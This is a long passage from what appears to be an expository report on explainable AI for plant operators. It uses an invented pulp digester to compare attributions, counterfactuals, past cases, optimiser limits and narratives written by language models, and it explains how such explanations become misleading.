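The plus sign in +2.4 means that the temperature reading raised the forecast, but it doesn't show whether the reading was high or low. The temperature may be below normal, in which case less lignin dissolves and Kappa rises, but it may also be above normal. If the mill's operators have always raised the temperature when Kappa was climbing, high temperatures and high Kappa will occur together in the records. A model trained on those records could learn to forecast high Kappa from a high temperature. It might forecast well, but an operator who took its attributions as advice would cool the digester when it needed heat.

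This problem is common in industrial data. *Causality-Informed Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2023) notes that plants often must run under feedback control for safety or efficiency. The control system adjusts its inputs in response to disturbances, so the recorded inputs are correlated with earlier disturbances.

The value +2.4 is an average that includes cases in which the model was not given the moisture, so even within the model it is not the effect of changing the temperature. In the worked figures, replacing only today's temperature with typical values would lower the forecast by 2.8. Also, the advice is to raise the temperature by 2 °C, which may be more or less than the difference between today's temperature and that of a typical shift.

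Kumar and colleagues show that an attribution can lead someone to change an input in the wrong direction, even when the model has only one input. Their model computes 2 − (x − 1)², which is highest when x is 1. The average x and the average output are both 0, so a person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and an attribution of +2. This person might infer that a fairly high x helped and try to raise it further, but any increase lowers the output.

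The sign of an attribution can also depend on the comparison data. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses a model that computes x₁ − x₂² for someone whose x₂ is 4. Raising x₂ lowers the score. If x₂ in the data is spread evenly between 2 and 5, its square averages 13, and the person's attribution for x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the attribution becomes +12. At the digester, comparing today with last winter instead of last month could turn a positive attribution for temperature into a negative one.

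### What would show that more heat will help

Rerunning the forecasting model with the temperature 2 °C higher is quick, but it shows only what the model would forecast. If the model learned the relationship backwards from the mill's records, the new forecast will be wrong too.

A simulation based on the chemistry of cooking and the flow of heat and liquor through the vessel would give better evidence, provided engineers had compared it with the mill's own results. Staff could also run a planned test in which they raise the temperature slightly, keep the other settings steady, and measure Kappa once the affected pulp comes out.

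Another option is a causal model, which specifies which variables affect which others and how strongly. Software can use it to predict what happens when somebody changes one of them. Software can also try to discover these relationships from plant data, but *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) shows how hard this is. The benchmark generates data from invented batch plants whose true causes are known. An unmeasured property of the raw material may change several measured variables together, although only one of them affects the product. A control loop may hold a real cause so steady that its effect hardly appears in the data.

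Ziletti tested eight methods, and all of them got worse as these difficulties were combined. Engineers would therefore need to supply much of the digester's causal model themselves. Researchers have also built causal knowledge into attributions. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adapts the Shapley calculation to account for how the inputs affect one another in the real world, which requires knowing those effects beforehand.

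### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the software to give a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this approach for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The usual method searches for the smallest change to the inputs that changes the output. Developers have to define "smallest", since 1 °C and one percentage point of moisture are not directly comparable. They can also rule out changes that nobody could make, such as a lower age for a loan applicant.

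For the invented digester, the software might report that the forecast would have been 28 if the temperature had been 3 °C higher and everything else the same. This is more specific than an attribution, because it gives a direction and an amount. But it still describes the model, and keeping everything else the same may be impossible. Hotter cooking uses up alkali faster, for example, so the alkali reading would change too.

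Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate the problem with a loan application. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender's model adds the salary to five times the balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. The applicant's total is $200,000, so a counterfactual explanation would suggest either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in this position save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 would then add $3,000 to the balance and bring the total to $225,000, so the applicant would need far less than the $25,000 raise in the counterfactual explanation.

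A counterfactual can also recommend a change that doesn't work. Karimi and colleagues imagine a team that moves a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual recommends a higher altitude. The higher site is colder, and the predicted yield may not improve. They prove that changing just the inputs named in a counterfactual will generally give the predicted result only if those inputs do not affect any others. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, adds that nobody can guarantee a recommended change will succeed without the full causal model, although a partial one can make success likely.

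### Similar past cases

Operators often look for precedents on their own. Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, interviewed and observed ten control room operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. When a reading drifted, the operators first plotted related variables over the previous eight hours or less. If the cause was still unclear, they went back weeks, months or a year to find a similar situation and see what had worked.

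To support this, the researchers built a screen for a digester. It showed the Kappa forecast with the five most similar past cases in which Kappa had stayed between 27 and 32. Next to these, a bar chart showed how much weight the model gave each sensor. Five operators tried the screen in February 2024. Four said the past cases and sensor weights together best helped them understand the forecast. For deciding what to adjust, three chose the past cases alone and one chose both.

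Zhang and colleagues call the past cases counterfactuals, but the software did not search for the smallest change that would bring Kappa into range. The results are therefore better evidence for showing operators precedents than for counterfactual explanations in the usual sense. The evidence is weak because only five people took part and some sensors had the wrong names. The study recorded the operators' preferences but did not measure whether they chose better adjustments.

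Operators at a German power plant also valued precedents. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues used a neural network that had learned to reproduce normal sensor readings. When the plant behaves abnormally, the network reproduces some readings badly, and the pattern of errors can be used to find similar events. The five operators interviewed said past events were especially useful when someone had already investigated them, because they might find a possible repair in the log book. They gave their highest ratings to an attribution chart, which showed the signals that contributed most to the anomaly and helped them decide where to send a colleague to look.

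A similar past case does not show that the cause is the same today. Sensors miss outside influences, and the pulp mill operators wanted more background on each case before they would treat it as comparable. Retrieving only cases that ended well, as the digester screen did, can also mislead operators. If they had raised the temperature in twenty similar situations and it had worked in five, the screen might show just those five. Software that offers precedents for an action should include cases where the action failed.

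### The limits behind an optimiser's choice

When an optimiser chooses an action, the reason for it may be a limit, such as the 2 °C cap at the invented digester. Many plants use model predictive control, in which the controller simulates the process some way into the future, finds the cheapest series of moves that stays within the limits, makes the first move and then plans again.

A limit is binding if the plan reaches it. The optimiser can report each limit's multiplier, which is the rate at which the lowest achievable cost would fall if someone loosened that limit slightly. In the invented case, suppose the 2 °C cap on temperature changes has a multiplier of €30 per degree. Raising the cap by 0.1 °C would then save about €3. If the alkali pump is running at 70% of its capacity, its limit has a multiplier of zero because a bigger pump would not improve the plan. The software can then answer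 "why not 4 °C?" by naming the temperature cap.

Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, published in May 2026, turn this into a complete method for explaining such controllers. Their software combines the multipliers with a diagram of the physical relationships and with patterns from past data. It considers five possible reasons in a fixed order:

1. A safety limit is binding.
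2. The alternatives are not feasible.
3. The action prevents a future violation.
4. The action saves money.
5. The action follows a historical pattern.

The first reason that the evidence supports becomes the main explanation.

When a limit seems to be responsible, the software removes it and solves the problem again. If the action changes and the process then breaks the limit, this confirms that the limit was the reason. The check matters because multipliers can be misleading. A binding limit sometimes has a multiplier of zero, and if two limits overlap, several sets of multipliers can be equally correct.

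In one example, a greenhouse controller turned the heating up to 70% at 07:45, when the air inside was already 21.9 °C. The forecast was for 5 °C outside and no sun. In simulation, the inside temperature at 10:30 was 20.2 °C with heating and 17.5 °C without it, which is below the lower limit of 18 °C. An attribution method that uses only current readings cannot identify this reason, because the controller was responding to a predicted drop in temperature.

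The researchers scored the explanations against reference answers written by people, on a scale where 1 is best. In the greenhouse, their method scored 0.478, against 0.311 for LIME and 0.304 for SHAP. Its lead over LIME was smaller in a standard simulated chemical plant, where it scored 0.406 against 0.356. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds for deciding which limits were binding, the scores rose to 0.880 for the chemical plant and 0.894 for a building's heating and cooling. The comparison with LIME is somewhat unequal because LIME has no access to the limits that the reference answers describe.

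Human raters were less impressed. Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated the explanations 3.43 out of 5 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. They also agreed poorly with one another, especially on accuracy. None of them was a plant operator, so the study does not show whether operators would find the explanations useful. These controllers are hard to follow because they act preventively, but Naagarajan and colleagues report that the software sometimes described a preventive action as a reaction to present conditions, with an error rate of up to 45% in the greenhouse.

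A multiplier also depends on the optimiser's model of the plant, which may be wrong. A binding limit may not be justified either. For example, an operator may know that the 2 °C cap was set for an older vessel and no longer makes sense.

### Advice from reinforcement learning

Some software has no explicit list of limits to inspect. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, 2025) trained a neural network to guide one simulated aircraft across a 40-by-40-nautical-mile square with a no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, the network estimates the total future reward for turning 5 degrees left, turning 5 degrees right or flying straight, and picks the action with the highest estimate.

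To explain the software's choices, the researchers calculated how sensitive the highest estimate was to each input. In the flight they analysed, the position of the no-fly zone mattered most as the aircraft passed close to it, and the target mattered most near the end. This seems sensible, but it does not explain any particular turn. The choice between left and right depends on the difference between their estimates, so an input that raises all three estimates equally will look important but have no effect on the choice.

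The no-fly zone in this example also stays in the same place throughout the simulation, so the network could not learn what happens when the zone moves. The network's sensitivity to its position may therefore mean very little. Mehmeti and colleagues present the work as preliminary and did not test the explanations with controllers. They plan to break the expected reward down into its parts, which would answer "why left?" more directly. For example, it could show a controller that the program turned left because it predicted a penalty for entering the zone on the right.

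### Choosing a model that people can read

One alternative is to use a model that needs no separate explanation, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a formula with a few terms. Such a model is interpretable by construction, which means that a person can follow its actual calculation. The model serves as its own explanation, so the two cannot differ. Lundberg and Lee, who developed SHAP for complex models, agree that a simple model is its own best explanation.

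They explain complex models anyway because, they argue, the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often too complex for even experts to interpret. Mehmeti and colleagues similarly argue that simpler models may overlook critical parts of air traffic control work. An operator may be worse off with a clear explanation of a poor forecast than with an approximate explanation of a good one.

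But the size of the accuracy gap depends on the task, and neither paper measures it for plant operation. A mill can measure it by training both kinds of model on the same data and comparing their errors on later shifts, particularly the unusual ones. If the simple model does about as well, the mill has little reason to accept the extra uncertainty of explaining a complex one.

Agent Mallard suggests another way to reduce the conflict. It works in airspace where aircraft follow fixed routes, so it chooses among a few lanes and heights instead of about 70 headings. A detailed simulator makes the difficult predictions, and readable rules choose the action. Many plants could divide the work in the same way, with a complex model forecasting Kappa and a short set of rules turning the forecast into advice. The operator could then read exactly how a forecast of 32 led to "raise the temperature by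 2 °C", although the forecast itself would still need explaining.

A formula with hundreds of terms is no easier to follow than a neural network, and people may make poor use of even a simple model. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when it was right. They were also worse at noticing its sizeable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. An interpretable model guarantees that the reason is faithful, but designers still have to find out whether it helps people decide.

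### Matching the reason to the question

Designers can begin with the question the operator is asking and then choose the calculation. The examples below all refer to the invented digester.

| Operator's question | Reason to compute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which procedure led to this advice? | The rule that applied and the facts that triggered it | Whether the rule suits this case |
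| Why is the forecast 32? | Attributions, shown with their baseline | Whether changing a reading would change Kappa |
| What would have given a forecast of 28? | A counterfactual explanation | Whether anyone can make that change without altering something else |
| Has this happened before, and what worked? | Similar past cases, including failures | Whether the cause is the same today |
| Why 2 °C and not 4? | The binding limit, confirmed by solving again without it | Whether the limit is sensible |
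| Why not add alkali instead? | The simulated result and cost of both plans | Whether the simulation fits today's conditions |
| Will 2 °C more bring Kappa down? | A tested simulation, a causal model or a planned trial | How far the result holds for today's chips |

The screen should normally show a reason for the action first, because the action is what the operator has to accept or reject. For the digester, this could be the simulated Kappa with and without the extra 2 °C, followed by the cap that ruled out a larger change. The attributions would come next, under a heading such as "why the forecast is 32". If the mill has no simulation or causal model, the software should state that it has not estimated the effect of the change. Attributions are easy to compute for almost any model, but if they were shown in place of that estimate, an operator would probably read +2.4 as the predicted effect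 of changing the temperature.

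## Putting the computed reason into the operator's words

The software produces attributions, counterfactuals and binding limits as names and numbers, and the names are usually ones the programmers chose. In the invented digester, it might store its largest reason as "TI4107_1H: +2.4". The operator needs something closer to "the cooking temperature raised the Kappa forecast by 2.4 compared with an average shift", and most of those words have to come from outside the calculation.

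### From sensor tags to familiar names

Control systems identify each sensor and setting by a tag, a short code that often reflects the software limits of decades ago. *From Natural Language to Control Signals* (Hellert, Agladze and colleagues, 2025) describes software that finds the right tag when an operator describes it in ordinary words. For a laser facility in Santa Barbara with about 300 tags, a dictionary pairs each tag with a descriptive name, so TMVST becomes TerminalVoltageSetPoint. A language model using this dictionary answered over 90% of 30 test queries correctly.

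An explanation has to translate in the opposite direction, from tag to words. This is easier because the program already has the exact tag and can look it up, but the result depends on the dictionary's accuracy and completeness. At the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California whose control system is over 40 years old, names were inconsistent and descriptions were sparse and often out of date. Letting a language model search the raw list cost about $1 per question. The team switched to an existing catalogue that arranges about 10,000 important tags by system and device type. An old mill would probably need a similar clean-up first, since one wrong entry would put the wrong equipment into every explanation that used it.

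The dictionary also has to distinguish a setpoint, the value someone has asked for, from a readback, the value the equipment reports. "Cooking temperature" could mean either. If the digester isn't reaching its setpoint, the operator needs to know which value the model used.

Many model inputs are quantities that developers have calculated rather than sensor readings. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecast of household electricity use with the attributions "lag_1: +0.23, weekofyear: -0.15, holiday_count: +0.08". For the householder, this means that last week's high use raised the forecast, the time of year lowered it, and a coming holiday raised it slightly. The attribution doesn't show that last week's use was high, so the software has to get that from the reading itself.

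If several inputs come from one sensor, such as the temperature now and an hour ago, the software can add up their SHAP values and report the total. Other inputs have no name that operators would use. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Its inputs include 32 abstract numbers that summarise where a patient's recorded conditions sit in a medical terminology. No doctor could interpret these one by one, so the researchers merged them into a single item. A plant could do the same with inputs like the day-of-the-month number that puzzled operators at the copper mine. A line such as "other inputs: +0.5" would at least show how much of the forecast has no plain explanation.

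### Normal ranges, the number of reasons and missing data

Operators judge a reading against its usual range. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave their system a table of thresholds from the medical literature. In that table, oxygen saturation is low at 91% or less, and blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, is high at 43 milligrams per decilitre or more.

An attribution compares the patient with an average patient, not with the threshold for a "high" value. In the NEURON data, the lowest urea value in a patient's first day averaged about 36. A value of 40 is above that average and could well raise the predicted risk, but it is below the threshold for "high". Writing "high urea raised the risk" would therefore misdescribe the patient, while leaving urea out because the value was unremarkable would hide a reason for the prediction. It is safer to give the reading, the usual range and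 the contribution separately.

The text also has to be short enough to read on shift. Lukassen and colleagues limited theirs to 200 words and six bullet points. One way to decide how many inputs to mention is to measure coverage, the share of the total attribution that belongs to the mentioned inputs, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the invented case, the four attributions are 2.4, 1.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in size, for a total of 5.2. A text that mentions only temperature and moisture covers 4.3 of this, or 83%. However, 4.3 is more than the 4.0 by which the forecast exceeds the average, so the text should mention that smaller effects account for the difference.

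The explanation should also tell the operator when data or results are missing. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) describe an assistant they built for electricity grid control rooms. It never replaces a missing measurement with zero. If fewer than half of the expected readings have arrived, it shows a message about incomplete data instead of an answer. If a simulation fails to reach a solution, it reports the result as unavailable, because "no violations found" would sound reassuring.

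### Templates and language models

The simplest way to turn the computed reason into a sentence is to fill in a template with names and numbers, as in MYCIN. The code chooses "raised" or "lowered" based on the sign of the attribution. Engineers can test every possible wording before the software goes live, and filling in a template takes almost no computing power. A mistake in a template appears in every message that uses it, which makes it easier to find and fix. But templates are monotonous, each new type of explanation needs a new one, and operators have to work out for themselves how the reasons fit together.

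A language model can connect the reasons, vary the wording and adjust the detail to the reader. Its mistakes also vary, so a person or a program has to check each narrative, even if earlier ones were correct.

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, were among the first to have a language model write such narratives. They gave GPT-4 a table of SHAP values and asked for a "plausible, fluent story" of no more than eight sentences about why the predictive model could have made its prediction. Members of the public found the narratives convincing in 93.2% of cases, and data scientists, who also saw the SHAP values, found them convincing in 77.8%.

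In a separate survey, 68 people answered questions about a credit-scoring model, sometimes using a narrative and sometimes using a SHAP chart. With a narrative, 83.8% chose the correct one-sentence summary of why an applicant had received a good or poor assessment, compared with 33.8% with a chart. Asked how a change in the inputs would affect the decision, 64.7% answered correctly with a narrative and 48.5% with a chart. When people had to pick the statement that matched the explanation, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. These results show that prose can be much easier to understand than a SHAP chart. Templates can also produce prose, but the researchers did not test one.

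Readers preferred the narratives, but that is not evidence that the narratives were true. Members of the public saw the narrative and facts about the case but not the attributions, so they could not tell whether the stated reasons were the model's. In one published narrative, a loan applicant lives in their own house, although the table above it lists the housing as rented. Readers found the narratives plausible, which is what the prompt had asked for. Five of the data scientists objected that the narratives contained assumptions that were not necessarily correct. The researchers did not test the narratives on experts in the fields concerned.

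### Explingo's Narrator and Grader

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, December 2024) introduced a method with separate prompts for writing a narrative and scoring it, called the Narrator and the Grader. Both used GPT-4o.

The Narrator's prompt contains the largest SHAP values, a note on how to read them, and a sentence about what the model predicts. In one example, a house's living area of 2,090 square feet has a contribution of 16,382.07. In the narrative, this becomes "increases the predicted house price by about $16,400". Someone who knows the application writes three to five sample narratives, which go into the prompt to set the style.

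The Grader's prompt contains the same SHAP values and the finished narrative. There are four measures:

- Accuracy is 1 if every value and direction in the narrative matches the SHAP values, and 0 otherwise. Leaving an input out does not count as an error.
- Completeness is 2 if every input appears with its value and direction, 1 if some of those details are missing, and 0 if a whole input is missing.
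- Fluency runs from 0 to 4 and measures how closely the style matches the samples.
- Conciseness also runs from 0 to 4, and ordinary code computes it from the number of words.

For conciseness, the developer sets a maximum number of words per input. A narrative within the resulting limit scores 4 and one at least twice as long scores 0. In between, the score is

4 × (2 − L / (F × L_max))

where L is the number of words, F the number of inputs and L_max the maximum per input. With four inputs and ten words for each, a narrative of 40 words scores 4 and one of 60 words scores 2. The researchers multiplied accuracy by four and completeness by two, so that each measure contributes up to 4 points to a total of 16.

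Zytek and colleagues generated 2,197 narratives about house prices, students' results, poisonous mushrooms and malicious PDF files. A plain instruction without samples scored a perfect 4.0 for both accuracy and completeness, but only 0.85 for conciseness. The best total, 15.03, came from one handwritten sample plus three that the software had generated and the Grader had approved. Accuracy fell to 3.8 with that combination, and to 3.1 with five handwritten samples alone. They suggest that samples make the task more complex and may contain errors. The 15.03 looks somewhat high, since the scores they give for the nine separate datasets average about 14.4.

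The Grader's accuracy marks agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 test narratives, and it passed only one of the 16 inaccurate ones. But the researchers had adjusted its prompt using the same 50 narratives, so it may do worse on new material. It gave one set of malware narratives zero for accuracy, probably because they used phrases such as "the larger file size" and the Grader had no information about normal file sizes. Both prompts need the usual ranges if the text will compare a reading with them.

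Writing and grading a narrative cost 0.38 cents on average, so the choice between narratives and templates is unlikely to depend on price. If a narrative scores too low, the software can show the original chart instead.

### What affects a narrative's score

Lukassen and colleagues tested which design choices matter most. They combined four forecasting models, three language models and eight ways of prompting, and supplied SHAP values, LIME values or no attributions. Two language models rated the resulting 660 explanations of household electricity forecasts from 1 to 5.

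The choice of language model affected scores most. Average scores were 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1, 4.29 for GPT-4o and 3.90 for the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the size of the gap is more informative than the ranking. A plain prompt scored 4.35, while the best method scored 4.44 but used seven times as much text. As in Explingo, adding examples reduced accuracy, from 4.70 to 4.33.

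Surprisingly, the attributions made almost no difference to the ratings. Explanations written with SHAP values averaged 4.28, and those written without attributions averaged 4.24. Only the rating for relevance to experts clearly improved, from 3.78 to 3.97. A language model given only the readings and the forecast can write a sensible account of why electricity use should rise in winter, but it cannot report what drove this particular forecast.

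The ratings therefore hardly distinguish a faithful explanation from what *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes as a narrative that merely rationalises an outcome. A developer who chose a design by those scores might conclude that the attributions were not worth computing.

### NEURON's clinical narratives

NEURON mixes templates and narration. Ordinary code writes the sections that list the model's main reasons and the patient's readings. A language model receives these along with medical reference material and the patient's notes, and writes a final paragraph that combines them.

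Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated the narrative 30 times from the same patient data. A different language model compared the narratives with a plain text version of the SHAP values, which is close to a template. The narratives scored 0.793 out of 1 for sense-making (how well the text picks out and organises the important factors), and the plain text scored 0.270. For usefulness, the narratives scored 0.823 and the plain text 0.502.

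Their faithfulness scores were nearly equal, at 0.761 and 0.753. These scores cast some doubt on the judge, because a plain list of SHAP values should score close to 1 for faithfulness to those values. The researchers think variation between runs may explain part of the shortfall. The comparison also favoured the narratives, which could draw on the notes and the reference material. Clinicians have not yet rated the narratives.

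Coverage of the attributions, which did not depend on the judge, was 0.942, so the narratives mentioned nearly all the inputs that mattered. But a mention counts toward coverage even if the text gives the wrong value or direction. The score was 0.718 on a stricter measure that requires the name, value and direction all to be correct. The language model also kept adding outside information that the prompt had forbidden.

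Another weakness is that the final paragraph mixes reasons for the model's prediction with inferences from the notes, which the earlier sections keep apart, as Meske and colleagues recommend. The language model is instructed not to mention attributions or how the predictive model works. In the published sample, low oxygen is "likely due to pulmonary edema", or fluid in the lungs. This may be medically sound, but a doctor cannot tell whether it is a reason for the prediction or an inference from the notes.

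### Grid assistants that report a solver's result

Designers can also keep the language model away from the numbers. Mylonas and colleagues list several assistants for electricity grids in which a language model calls engineering software. GridMind, for example, is connected to solvers, programs that calculate how power will flow and what would happen if a line failed. The team's own assistant, which they tested on a model of the Greek transmission network, handles a question in five steps:

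1. The operator types a question, such as when the load peaked on a certain day.
2. The language model picks one of nine permitted tools and fills in details such as the data source and the date.
3. The software checks the request and runs the tool. Three of the tools need the operator's approval first.
4. The results come back as numbered facts, each with its quantity, unit and time.
5. The language model writes an answer using the fact numbers, and the software replaces these with the actual figures.

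If the language model types a figure itself, the software withholds the answer and shows a plain list of results.

The researchers ran 118 tasks five times each. Every figure in the 331 answers and messages that contained numbers could be traced to a computed result or to a checked detail of the request. When they removed the protective software and let the same language model answer freely, this was true of only 39.2% of answers.

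This arrangement guarantees where a number came from, but not that it answers the question. In 11 of 310 runs on ordinary tasks, the language model chose the wrong data source, date, hour or number of records. It answered one question about wind power with genuine figures from the solar forecast. A line in each answer lists the tool and the details used, so an operator who reads it can spot the mistake. The researchers plan to test whether operators notice these mistakes.

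The language model still writes the sentences around the figures. Words such as "high", "because" and "adding to" are not numbers, so they go unchecked unless developers make them depend on computed facts too.

Mylonas and colleagues also tried replacing the language model with a simple program that recognises a fixed set of words. It completed 77.4% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 92.5% for the full system. It could not handle questions that needed two tools, and it mistook some requests about wind for requests about solar. But whenever it picked the right tool, the fixed wording of the results was good enough, so the language model was useful on these tasks mainly for understanding the question. The tasks involved giving facts rather than reasons, so they do not show that templates are enough for explanations. Still, a mill could reasonably use a language model to interpret the operator's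 question and a template to state the reasons.

### Two texts for the invented digester

Suppose that the invented mill tries both methods on the forecast of 32. The template produces this:

*Kappa forecast: 32.0. Average shift: 28.0. Contributions to the difference:*

- *Cooking temperature, 161 °C (usually 162–166 °C): +2.4*
- *Chip moisture, 54% (usually 45–52%): +1.9*
- *Alkali charge, 18.2% of dry wood (usually 18.5–20.5%): −0.6*
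- *Residence time, 3.8 hours (usually 3.6–4.2 hours): +0.3*

*Effect of raising the temperature by 2 °C: not estimated.*

The language model receives the same figures and writes:

*Kappa is heading for 32, about 4 above an average shift. The cook is running slightly cool and the chips are wetter than usual, so less lignin is dissolving. The low alkali charge is adding to the rise.*

The narrative is easier to take in, and it connects the readings to what is happening inside the vessel. It leaves out only the residence time, so its coverage is 94%. The two texts differ on the alkali charge.

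## How a convincing explanation comes to be false

In the invented digester's template, the alkali charge has an attribution of −0.6, so it lowered the Kappa forecast. In the narrative, however, the low charge adds to the rise. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, call this kind of error a plausible falsehood, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the computed explanation.

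The sentence about alkali sounds reasonable because, chemically, less alkali should leave more lignin in the pulp. The language model wrote what a pulp engineer who hadn't seen the attributions might have written. But the −0.6 attribution is odd too, because it means that the shortage of alkali lowered the forecasting model's prediction of Kappa.

An explanation can go wrong in four places:

1. The data or the model may misdescribe the plant.
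2. The attribution may misdescribe the model.
3. The narrative may misdescribe the attribution.
4. A language model may explain its own advice, with no separate computation behind the words.

In the digester example, the model represents the plant incorrectly, and the narrative misreports the attribution. The two errors happen to cancel out, so the resulting sentence describes the vessel correctly even though it is wrong about the model.

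### How the model learned the effect of alkali backwards

Operators at the invented mill cut the alkali charge when the wood cooks easily. Suppose the mill cooks two kinds of wood equally often. For the easy kind, the operators charge 18.6% alkali and get an average Kappa of 27.6. The other kind is harder to cook, so they charge 20.2% and still get an average of 28.4. Nobody records which kind of wood is in the vessel.

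In these records, Kappa was 0.8 lower when the charge was 1.6 points lower, so a model trained on them estimates a drop of 0.5 per point. Today's charge of 18.2% is 1.2 points below the average of 19.4%, so the model lowers its forecast by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Within either kind of wood, however, each extra point of alkali might lower Kappa by 1.5. If today's wood is an ordinary mixture and the charge is low because a pump is failing, the shortage will raise Kappa by 1.8. The model has subtracted 0.6 instead, so its forecast is 2.4 too low, and Kappa will be 34.4. If the operators have instead cut the charge because the wood is easy, the forecast is only 0.8 too low.

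The kind of wood is a confounder, which means it affects both the charge and the Kappa number and so creates a link between them that alkali did not cause. Box (1966), in *Use and Abuse of Regression*, described a similar problem in a chemical process, where an unmeasured impurity creates a link between pressure and yield. He distinguished between predicting a result by passive observation and improving it by deliberate change. Pressure readings can help predict the yield as long as people run the process as they did when they collected the data. But changing the pressure may not improve the yield, because the link between them came from the impurity.

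In *Quality Quandaries*, Box (1996) warned that a formula fitted to routinely collected data may predict well and still be "totally misleading" about causes. The problem also arises outside factories. *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) analyzed sales data and got the correct sign for an effect by accounting for several confounders.

The narrative hid this problem by giving the operator the reason they expected. Someone who saw "alkali charge, low: −0.6" would have had reason to ask why the model had the effect backwards, and might then have checked the wood and the pump.

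The hidden error also affects the choice of action. If Kappa is really heading for 34.4, a 2 °C change may be too small. If the operator asks "why not add alkali instead?", software that reruns the forecasting model with the charge back at 19.4% will raise the forecast from 32.0 to 32.6, although in the invented figures the extra alkali would lower Kappa by 1.8.

The template is not safe on its own either, because an operator could take −0.6 as advice to cut alkali further. A surprising sign may be correct, because the effect of one reading can depend on the others, but it is still a reason to investigate the model. An explanation that makes the sign seem expected takes away that reason.

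A chart can hide the problem as well as prose can. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation, uses a model that predicts whether customers will renew a subscription. A bar chart ranks the discount, the advertising spend and the number of reported bugs as the most important inputs, which looks sensible. The analysts find relationships that make little intuitive sense only when they plot how each input changes the prediction. The bar chart leaves out whether each input raises or lowers the prediction, and this is often what reveals that a model is confounded.

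### When the attribution misdescribes the model

So far the −0.6 has correctly described the model, but the model was wrong about alkali. The attribution method may also describe the model incorrectly. One sign of this is that two methods produce different explanations of the same model.

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) combined five models to predict defaults, using a public set of 32,581 loan applications. They computed SHAP values for 100 applications and LIME values for 50. Across these samples, the two methods' top ten inputs had eight in common, but in a different order. LIME's top input, whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

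The researchers measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of inputs that the two methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Eight inputs make 28 pairs, so the result of 0.43 corresponds to 20 pairs in the same order and 8 in opposite orders. With so few inputs, that much agreement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

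SHAP and LIME measure different things, so they can disagree and both be right, but software that merges their scores hides the disagreement. Pratama and Tseng put both sets of scores on a common scale, averaged them, and passed the top four inputs to a language model as the reasons for the prediction. They later concluded that averaging two rankings that disagree produces a third that is "not the consensus of anything". An operator who read those reasons could not tell that another reasonable calculation would have ordered them differently.

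Cutting the list to four also lost information. On average, the four largest attributions made up 72.3% of the total for an application, so more than a quarter of the computed explanation never reached the language model.

SHAP and LIME share a weakness that someone can exploit. Both run the model on altered versions of a case, many of which could never occur in reality. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a program that first checked whether an input looked like a real case or an altered one. It judged real defendants by race alone and applied a harmless rule to the altered cases. Because LIME and SHAP mostly tested the harmless rule, they produced explanations that made the program look unbiased.

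Nobody is likely to rig a Kappa model in this way. But a model that hasn't been rigged can also behave strangely on impossible combinations of readings, and part of the explanation may then describe behaviour that never affects a real forecast.

A correct attribution can still leave out something important when one input summarises others. In Pratama and Tseng's data, the lender's loan grade reflects the interest rate and the applicant's record of past defaults. The combined model relied heavily on the grade, and a past default ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs. A letter based on the attributions would not mention a past default, even if the default caused the poor grade. Pratama and Tseng write that such a letter may be "accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision".

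The same problem could arise at a pulp mill with the H-factor, a standard figure that combines cooking time and temperature. If a model uses the H-factor, the explanation of its recommendation may show the temperature reading as having almost no influence, even though the H-factor is calculated partly from temperature.

### How often narratives contradict the attributions

In a November 2026 study, Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how accurately language models turn SHAP values into prose. They used four public datasets: German loan applications from the 1970s, a survey of employees in Saudi Arabia, records of Portuguese secondary school students, and records of American law students. For each dataset, they trained a model to predict a bad outcome, such as failing the school year, and picked 100 people it had marked as a risk. The predicted outcome led to an adverse decision, such as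 refusing a loan or assigning remedial classes.

Five language models then wrote an explanation for each person. The prompt contained the person's details, the averages for people who had received a favourable decision, the three largest SHAP values with their signs, and instructions for reading a SHAP value. A sixth language model extracted the claims from each text, and the researchers compared the claims with the original figures. They checked 100 of the extractions by hand, and 94 were completely correct.

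They scored each narrative on three measures:

- Value accuracy is the share of stated input values that are correct.
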